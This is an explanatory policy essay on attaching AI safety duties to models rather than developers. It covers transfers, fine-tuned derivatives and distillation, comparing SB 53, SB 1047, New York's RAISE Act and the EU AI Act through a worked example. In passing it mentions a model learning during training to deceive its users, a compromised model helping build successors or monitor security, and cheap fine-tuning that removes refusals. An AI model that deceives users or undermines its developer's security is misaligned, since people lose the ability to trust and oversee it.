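# Attaching AI safety obligations to models rather than to the organizations that build them

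## What it means for an obligation to follow a model

An AI safety obligation is a duty to reduce or respond to the dangers of an AI model, such as by testing it before release, guarding it against theft or reporting accidents. Governments write these duties into statutes and licences, and AI companies write them into their safety policies. The duty usually rests on the company that trained the model, but that company can pass the model to a subsidiary, sell it, license it or put it online for anyone to download. The new holder may have made no safety commitments. An obligation that follows the model would bind the new holder because it holds or runs the model, just as some duties over land bind whoever owns it.

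When an AI model changes hands, the recipient gets a file of numbers. Leading AI models are neural networks, and these numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections inside the network, which training adjusts to improve its outputs. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the network fits together) and enough computing power can run the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) limits the word "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture. The chat window and the filter that blocks dangerous requests belong to the surrounding "system", and a filter on the developer's own servers is not transferred with the weights.

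Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, making the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that publication is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, but nobody can delete the copies on other people's machines, and the developer cannot make those people install a fix.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. One way is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. A hospital group, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. This usually costs far less than building a leading system from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, meaning a model made from another model's weights. Copies, merged models and compressed versions are also derivatives. The chain from an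 original model to its derivatives is its lineage.

In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so it gains abilities from the teacher even though its maker never uses the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

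Laws usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that this measure appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. American laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

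### Trigger, duty-holder and required act

A rule about AI models has three parts, which a drafter can set separately. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, such as a model's training compute or a company's revenue. The duty-holder is the person or organization that must meet the obligation and is penalized for failing to. The required act is what the duty-holder must do. An obligation follows a model only if the rule makes each later holder of the model a duty-holder, and the choice of trigger alone cannot do that.

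California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good example. Its text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA's archive of AI legislation. The Act's duties are triggered by a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations of compute, and fall on the "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and comply with a safety framework.

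If the developer sells the model, the buyer has neither trained it nor started its training. Under the Act's wording, the buyer is not a frontier developer, so it has none of these obligations unless it later trains a frontier model itself. The seller is still a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model. But its framework need only apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and it need only report incidents that concern "its" models. The Act's definitions do not settle whether a model remains the seller's after the sale. A statute triggered by a model can therefore leave a working model with no one clearly responsible for it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* raises concerns about this kind of gap, and treats the exact boundary between model and system as secondary so long as some identifiable entity bears each obligation.

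People commonly call a statute like SB 53 "model-based", but a model can trigger an obligation that doesn't follow it to a new owner. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls a rule model-based when a property of a model triggers it, and entity-based when a property of a company does, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The paper separates the trigger from the rule's substance and describes a hybrid, in which a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP would come under duties covering its whole business, including its defences against sabotage by its own staff. These distinctions are useful for deciding which developers to cover and what to demand of them. Under all three approaches, the developer owes the duty, and a company that merely buys the finished model does not.

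For a while, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill would have moved a developer's obligations along with its model in some cases. Under a 2025 print on the New York State Senate's website, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient would "be considered the large developer" and take on the bill's requirements. This narrow clause would not have covered a licence or a sale in which the seller kept some rights. Downloading or stealing the weights would not have triggered it either, because neither conveys those rights.

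The same print also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, which widened only the range of models covered. The duties still applied only to a "large developer", and to qualify as one, a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A small firm could therefore distill a frontier model, own a regulated model, and have no duties. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that the first version of the Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, kept the distillation clause for models that cost more than $5 million in compute.

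The final Act's definitions keep neither clause. On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated to bring New York into line with California, National Law Review reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines the frontier developer as California does, by who trained the model. One trace of the older idea remains in the requirement that a large frontier developer file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The state may learn of a sale that way, but a buyer that has not trained a frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

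European law moves duties along the chain more readily, but for systems rather than models. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can become its "provider", the role to which the main duties attach. The original company is then no longer the provider of that system, but must still cooperate and hand over necessary information. *The Law of Stop* (2026) stresses that provider status passes only for the specific system. General-purpose models have separate obligations in another chapter of the Act. According to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a company that builds on someone else's model usually owes documentation for the layers it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data, and passes along the original provider's documentation for the rest. To decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model, the EU uses a threshold of one third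 of the original training compute, while California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed number of operations.

### Where a promise stops

A safety promise can lapse under ordinary company law because each company is a separate legal person, and a promise binds the person who made it. An affiliate is a different legal person even if it has the same owner, staff and building. A buyer of assets is generally not bound by the seller's promises about the seller's own conduct, unless the contract or a statute provides otherwise. A licensee makes its own promises to the licensor, who may have little interest in enforcing them. The developer may have no dealings at all with the public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

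*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how a model normally reaches its users. A developer trains it, a deployer adapts it for some purpose, typically on a cloud company's machines, and no one controls the whole chain. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customize the model in the settings where harm occurs.

The same work warns against placing every duty on one party, who would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. A company that fine-tunes a model, for example, cannot describe training data it has never seen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the original developer of a software agent's model cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Anyone drafting a duty that follows a model therefore has to consider both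 who will hold the model later and what that holder will be able to do.

### Model M, from A to F

One invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. Developer A trains model M with 2×10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold. A undertakes to test M for dangerous capabilities after every significant change, to maintain safeguards against misuse, to guard the weights and to report serious incidents. Then M starts to travel:

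- A moves M to B, an affiliate under the same owner.
- C, a cloud company, hosts M on its servers for B.
- D obtains a copy under licence and fine-tunes it for a product of its own.
- E buys ordinary access to M, collects its answers and distils them into a smaller model.
- B later publishes M's weights, and F, whom none of the others has heard of, downloads them.

Suppose two rules each require the acts that A promised. The entity-based rule binds any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, a figure Ball and Ramakrishnan use as an example, and it covers all of that company's models. A spends more than that, and each of the others, counted alone, spends less. The rule that follows the model binds anyone who holds or runs M or a derivative of M, but only for acts within their power. It could identify M by training compute or by name, as the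 US government did when it placed an export control on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

| | Entity-based rule | Rule that follows the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **B**, affiliate | B owes nothing, unless the rule counts affiliates as one company. | B owes everything A undertook, from the day it receives the weights. |
| **C**, cloud host | C owes nothing for hosting M. | C must guard the copy on its servers and report the incidents it learns of. |
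| **D**, fine-tuner | D owes nothing while its spending stays below the line, however much it changes M. | D must test its version, maintain safeguards, guard the weights and report incidents, because that version is a derivative. |
| **E**, distiller | E owes nothing while its spending stays below the line. | E owes nothing if the rule stops at weights, which E never had; if the rule also names distilled models, E owes what D owes. |
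| **F**, downloader | F owes nothing. | F must maintain safeguards and report incidents as soon as it runs M, whether or not anyone knows who F is. |

The entity-based column understates the rule's effect, since A remains bound throughout. If the rule also covers how A disposes of its models, A may have had to assess the transfer to B beforehand or obtain promises from B in return. C's entry depends on whether C develops frontier models itself, as several large cloud companies do. If it does, its own research would put it above the spending line, whether or not it hosted M.

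When an obligation follows a model from developer A to developer B, it is still unclear whether A remains bound. The print of the New York bill made the recipient "the large developer" but did not state whether the seller was released. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the original provider loses that role but must still help the new provider. A drafter could also keep A fully bound alongside B. The regulator could then pursue both, but A would no longer have the model it was required to keep safe.

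## Choosing the trigger: features of the company or features of the model

Before safety duties can follow model M, some trigger has to bring M or its developer under the rule. American and European lawmakers have mostly used a feature of the model, its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a feature of the company, its spending on AI research. Their objections to compute thresholds are strong, but several of their other arguments concern who should bear a duty or what it should require, and a drafter can accept those without adopting their trigger.

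### Training compute as a proxy for danger

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built this way tend to drift from their purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they argue that this one never had much evidence behind it and is getting worse. No research has found that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The drafters of California's vetoed SB 1047 chose that threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

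In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to work through a question before answering. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, but Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They rely partly on a Microsoft research paper's estimate that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, and they admit the estimate could be wrong. Within months, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

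Models like o1 also perform better when they get more computing power while answering, which engineers call inference compute. Whoever runs the model chooses how much to use, so two holders of the same weights can get quite different performance from them, even though the developer has already fixed the training compute. That counts against using training compute as the trigger, and in favour of putting some duties on whoever runs the model, because that person controls part of what the model can do.

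Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that AI was easier to regulate while larger pretraining runs drove progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Regulators could track a few companies by their purchases of chips and energy, and roughly forecast a model's performance from those inputs. If progress comes from other methods, more companies can reach the frontier by routes that are harder to monitor. Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing their developers.

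A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. A developer whose model passes the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, but the Act provides for this to succeed only "exceptionally".

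Then there is the counting. Pretraining once took about 99 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the later stages took perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP on pretraining, and the later stages make up 15 percent of the total. The total is then about 1.06×10^26, so the model is over the American threshold if the law counts every stage and under it if the law counts only pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions:

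- Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones. Does the compute that produced the data count?
- Training runs fail and restart from a saved checkpoint. Does the lost work count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?
- If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, does the new model inherit the old one's status?

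They concede that a legislature could answer all of these questions. But different states may answer them differently, and developers near the threshold will favour whichever answer keeps them below it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, also expect companies to spend resources on gaming the threshold, whereas *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists resistance to manipulation among compute's advantages. These views are compatible, because a company would struggle to hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP but can argue about which operations to include. Model M, at twice California's threshold, would probably be covered under most of the possible answers.

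Triggers based on other features of a model also have problems. In May 2024 SB 1047 also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that year. This test was meant to cover highly capable models trained with relatively little compute. Legislators later replaced it with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts. A model then had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, which narrowed the bill's future reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers based directly on dangerous capabilities, arguing that researchers still dispute how to measure them and that a developer could stay unregulated by not looking for them.

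Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead. This test does not depend on any training method, and they consider it easier to measure and much harder to game. It assumes that risk grows with the number of people exposed, which is truer of a faulty product than of a weapon. The test could therefore miss a model with only ten users, even if it helped them make a pathogen. It also cannot be applied before release, when a model has no users, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many it has.

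*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares possible triggers by how early they can be measured, how hard they are to measure and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute can be measured early, but the report concludes that lawmakers should not use it alone and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

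If a rule follows the model, later holders as well as developers must be able to tell that it applies. Training compute depends on both the parameter count and the amount of training data. D and F can count M's parameters once they have the weights, but they cannot tell from the file how much data A used. A would have to pass the figure on, or a regulator would have to publish a list of covered models.

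### What counts as a new model

Laws often tie testing or disclosure requirements to the release of a new model. But developers also produce new capabilities by fine-tuning an old model, combining several models, or adding scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Requiring full disclosure after every small adjustment would be absurd, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can write a general test that separates small adjustments from important ones.

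They would require the company to report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. They take the same approach to the "model spec", a document setting out how a model should behave. The company could divide its products into models however it liked, as long as an up-to-date published spec covered each publicly available one.

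This is a good way to write the duty, but it doesn't require an entity-based trigger. A law could demand the same periodic reports from anyone who holds a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The solution also depends on the same organization reporting each time. Once D has fine-tuned its copy of M, A's reports no longer cover what D is running, and somebody must decide whether D's version still counts as M. An entity-based rule avoids that question only by leaving D out, unless D itself spends enough to be covered.

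### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would not show up in tests of any one model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to train powerful models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch such failures. It might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Each could pass its own tests even if the two were dangerous together. Dozens or hundreds of small models working together could raise a similar problem without any of them reaching the compute threshold.

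They compare frontier AI developers to banks. Drugs usually do not become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them product by product. But a bank's internal failure can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so American regulators supervise many financial institutions as institutions. In their view, a frontier developer poses a similar risk because a compromised model may help build its successors or monitor the company's security.

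These examples make a convincing case that the duties should cover the developer's staff, secrets and internal use of AI as well as its models. They also show why selling a model should not release the developer from all of them. If A sells M, A still has its algorithmic secrets and its other models, and the buyer can't vet A's employees. But one of the buyer's own employees could steal M, so a duty to guard the weights has to bind the buyer as well.

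A law can identify a company by a model it has trained and then regulate the whole company, so these arguments don't require a drafter to use spending as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe this hybrid.

### Spending tests and hybrids

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and concentrate scarce regulatory expertise on perhaps five to ten American firms. It would also need fewer updates than a technical threshold, because the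 leading companies change more slowly than their models.

The model trigger in their hybrid could also be a training-compute cost of at least $100 million, or a compute test combined with a spending test. They think a hybrid would keep some of the drawbacks of compute thresholds but could be a sensible intermediate step.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal for federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes much the same form. It would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Some of the duties concern models, such as government testing for biological and cyber risks, and others concern the company, such as quarterly reports on how far it has automated its own AI research. ARI accepts that compute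 is an imperfect proxy, and wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

Requiring a developer to meet both tests keeps the law's reach narrow, as ARI intends. It also exempts any developer that does not meet both. A company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model would probably meet neither.

The blueprint places its duties on covered developers, though one sentence could suggest that they follow the model. ARI would apply the standards and the government checks to covered models "regardless of who is using them or where they are being used". According to the surrounding text, this wording brings in models that a developer uses internally and has not released. A company that buys a finished model has not trained one, so it does not take on the developer's duties.

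### When the company shrinks, sells or closes

A model's capabilities don't change when its developer's budget does. Suppose company A, which trained model M, spends $1.5 billion on research in 2026, cuts this to $300 million in 2027 and plans the same for 2028. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, A stays under the rule in 2027 because of its 2026 spending but leaves it in 2028, while M still runs on its servers. ARI's version has a similar gap, because A would drop out a year after it stopped training models altogether, even though it "has trained" M. If A goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell M's weights.

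Company-level triggers can also miss small companies. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-level thresholds because small organizations can build influential and risky models, and they give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They mainly criticize conventional measures such as head count, which may make even Anthropic and OpenAI look small and could cover a huge retailer that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude the retailer, but it would still miss a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply or gets one from someone else.

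A compute trigger does not reliably cover small firms either. Meyers and colleagues think a smaller model derived from a larger one likely inherits the original's risks, even if its own training compute falls below the threshold. To cover such models, the rule would have to consider what a model was derived from as well as its training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They would keep it even then, because the leading developers would still create risks of their own. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. They mention strict rules on who may use or possess powerful models, but worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work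 without close international coordination. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

Rules on possession would follow M to F, so the paper's concession comes close to the case for a model-based rule. The doubts it raises about such a rule concern enforcement and liberty, and a better trigger would not remove them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a company that tries to avoid the spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before. A court can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners have abused it. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for whether firms are under common control. Ball and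 Ramakrishnan expect any attempt at evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

This reply is persuasive when A moves M to its affiliate B, but it fails for a genuine sale to an unrelated firm. All of these doctrines depend on some connection between the companies, such as shared ownership or management. If the buyer pays a fair price and A keeps no control over M, a court has no sham to disregard. The result might differ if A kept most of the profits and an option to buy M back, because the sale would then look more like a sham.

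The gap is wider than it first appears because the sample definition counts money spent on activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models, which may not include the price of a finished model. A firm could pay $3 billion for M, run it for millions of customers and remain outside the rule, provided it did little research of its own. The most likely buyers of a leading model are probably other large developers, which the rule would cover anyway. The problem is more serious for older models and for weights sold in a bankruptcy.

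New York's legislators treated splitting a company and selling a model as separate problems. The 2025 print of the RAISE bill on the New York State Senate website required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would obstruct penalties or other remedies. Neither condition describes an honest sale, but a separate clause made a buyer of full rights to a model the new "large developer" even if no one had acted in bad faith.

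The table shows what would happen if A sold M outright to an unrelated company.

| Trigger | A after the sale | The buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spends over $1 billion a year on AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Stays under the rule while its spending stays above the line | Comes under the rule only if its own research spending passes the line |
| Has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP (California's basic test) | Remains a frontier developer | Stays outside unless it has trained such a model itself |
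| Has trained such a model and spent $100 million on training in the past year (ARI) | Stays under the rule while it keeps spending on training | Stays outside unless it meets both tests itself |
| Holds or runs a model above 10^26 FLOP | Stays under the rule only if it keeps a copy or holds another such model | Comes under the rule on receiving M |

California's test depends on who trained M, while the last test in the table depends on who has M now. The last test covers the buyer but may release A, so a drafter who wants to bind both has to name both.

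### Regulating uses instead

Another school of thought would regulate what people do with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply part of its reasoning in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay mainly about misuse. Their example is a phishing email that asks its victim to open an attachment before an urgent deadline. The email looks like any other, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model is never given. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in the scanners that check incoming mail.

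*AI safety is not a model property* allows a few exceptions to the claim in its title. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful in any context, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. O'Keefe's position is more useful to a drafter, who has to assign particular measures to particular people.

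Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on context. If so, M could be harmless in D's product and dangerous in F's hands, and a certificate that A earned for M would be little evidence of its safety in either case. That is a reason to put duties on D and F, who know the context, rather than to give up on obligations that follow a model. AI Snake Oil recommends requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Such a rule would bind C, the cloud company, as soon as it hosted M, regardless of how much C spent on research or who trained the model.

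Those who favour regulating uses argue that a model's size is a poor guide to harm. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* notes that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large general-purpose one, and suggests examining whether a model's training data suit its task. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it is so general and adaptable.

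But use-based rules can be very burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that legislators cannot foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, and that some dangers arise before anyone uses it. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this, and they may be the victims.

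A use-based rule has one large advantage in regulating the later holders of M. It would bind D and F because of what they do, so a regulator would not have to prove that their models descend from M or find out what anyone had spent. But it would not require anyone to protect an unused copy of M from theft.

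## Deciding which later versions of a model are covered

A rule attached to M must specify which later versions of M it covers. Some will come from A and others from modifiers such as D.

When A updates M itself, the EU treats the result as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a provider does to a model, from the start of its large pretraining run onward, as part of that model's lifecycle. Giving an update a new name therefore doesn't end A's duties to keep M's documentation current and to keep assessing M's systemic risks. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

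California's SB 53 calls for a new transparency report on a "substantially modified" model but lets the developer decide which versions qualify. The text in AGORA's archive requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer makes that decision.

It is harder to decide whether D's versions are covered, because D may not know how A trained M and A can't see what D does with its copy. The EU AI Act does not define how much a model must change to count as a new one, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* warns that this leaves it unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

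### SB 1047's derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, had the most detailed definition of a descendant. Alongside the "covered models" above its thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, it defined a "covered model derivative" as any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
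- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Someone who used more than 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on all the duties of its developer. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

Under the fuller text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), someone who held only a derivative would have had no developer's duties, which stayed with the original developer. A would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both M and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released M if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. A would have had to secure and be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, so it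 would not have needed a way to switch off F's downloaded copy.

The $10 million condition left a gap. Suppose compute costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the price at which 10^26 FLOP costs the bill's $100 million. Any fine-tuning run below 10^25 FLOP then costs less than $10 million, and under a literal reading of the bill, the resulting model is neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Yet the bill's sponsors presumably wanted to cover a version of M that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. Such a model might still have counted as a copy "combined with other software" once somebody built a product around it. A would at least have had to consider such changes beforehand, because its testing procedure had to assess the risks of modifications made after training.

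### The EU's one-third line

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for M is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP.

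The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The Commission also reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, so someone else has to assess it.

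If D cannot be expected to know M's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, the line becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

M's true compute is twenty times the systemic-risk threshold, so D's threshold falls to one-twentieth of its level if A does not disclose the figure. D therefore has good reason to ask for it. A must record its computational resources in its documentation for regulators, but the European Commission's published answers to common questions do not list them among what A must give to companies building on M.

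If D becomes a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. Its risk duties are heavier because its version inherits M's presumed systemic risk. D must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. A remains the provider of M, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may have to comply.

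### Whose compute SB 53 counts

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A reader could easily conclude that a company becomes a frontier developer by adding a single FLOP to a model that already exceeds the threshold.

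SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" rules that out. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." enough compute to meet the threshold. On the ordinary meaning of those words, D must itself use more than 10^26 FLOP, and compute that someone else used on the base model does not count toward that total.

Counting later training still prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by leaving out a later stage. For example, a developer that uses 8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1×10^26 itself, which is above the threshold. A modifier, however, can produce a frontier model without being a frontier developer. D's version of M is a frontier model because more than 10^26 FLOP went into it, but D is not a frontier developer.

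### Three training runs by D

Suppose D fine-tunes M, which took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, using 1×10^25, 4×10^25 or 7×10^25 FLOP. If compute costs $1.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, M cost $240 million and D's runs would cost $12 million, $48 million and $84 million respectively, so every run passes SB 1047's cost test. A keeps its duties for M itself in all cases. The table shows who is responsible for D's version.

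| D's fine-tuning | SB 1047 | EU, if D knows M's compute | EU, if D cannot know or estimate it | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1×10^25 FLOP | A, because D's version is a derivative | A, as provider of M | D | Not D, and A's position is unclear |
| 4×10^25 FLOP | D, as developer of a new covered model | A, as provider of M | D | Not D, and A's position is unclear |
| 7×10^25 FLOP | D, as developer of a new covered model | D | D | Not D, and A's position is unclear |

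The same run of 4×10^25 FLOP makes D responsible under SB 1047 but gives D no duties under SB 53. Whether A has duties for D's version under SB 53 is unclear because, as with a sale, the Act does not specify whether that version is still one of A's models. In the EU, A remains the only provider if D knows M's compute. A's duties there for a version below the threshold are limited in practice, because A can allow for changes it foresees but cannot test a model that D keeps on its own machines.

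At 7×10^25 FLOP, D is only 5 percent over the EU line. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, provided they are the company's best judgement. If A estimated M's compute at 2.2×10^26 instead of 2×10^26, the line would rise to 7.3×10^25 and D would fall below it.

### Composer 2

The EU test can be applied to Composer 2, a model that the coding-software company Cursor released in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor pretrained it further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

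Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. After users found references to it, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model had taken. The EU threshold is a third of the base model's compute, so Cursor exceeded it by a factor of about nine.

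A modifier crosses the EU line when its own training uses more than a third as much compute as the base model's training did, or more than a quarter of the combined total. By Robinson's figure, the base made up a quarter of Composer 2's total and Cursor's training made up the other three quarters, which puts Cursor over the line. The figure would have to be badly wrong to change this result, because Cursor would stay under the line only if the base accounted for at least three quarters.

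Cursor is therefore the provider of Composer 2 under the Commission's indicator, if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model and is on the EU market. It may not be general-purpose. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said the company trained it only on code and that "It won't be able to write poems", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The guidelines exempt models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting weather.

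An earlier draft also gave coding as an example of a narrow task. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a paper hosted by Oxford University, Hacker and Holweg convincingly objected that code runs hospitals, banks and weapons, so a model that can write any of it is hardly narrow. The final guidelines do not list coding as a narrow task, and a footnote counts code as text, which makes it harder for Cursor to claim an exemption.

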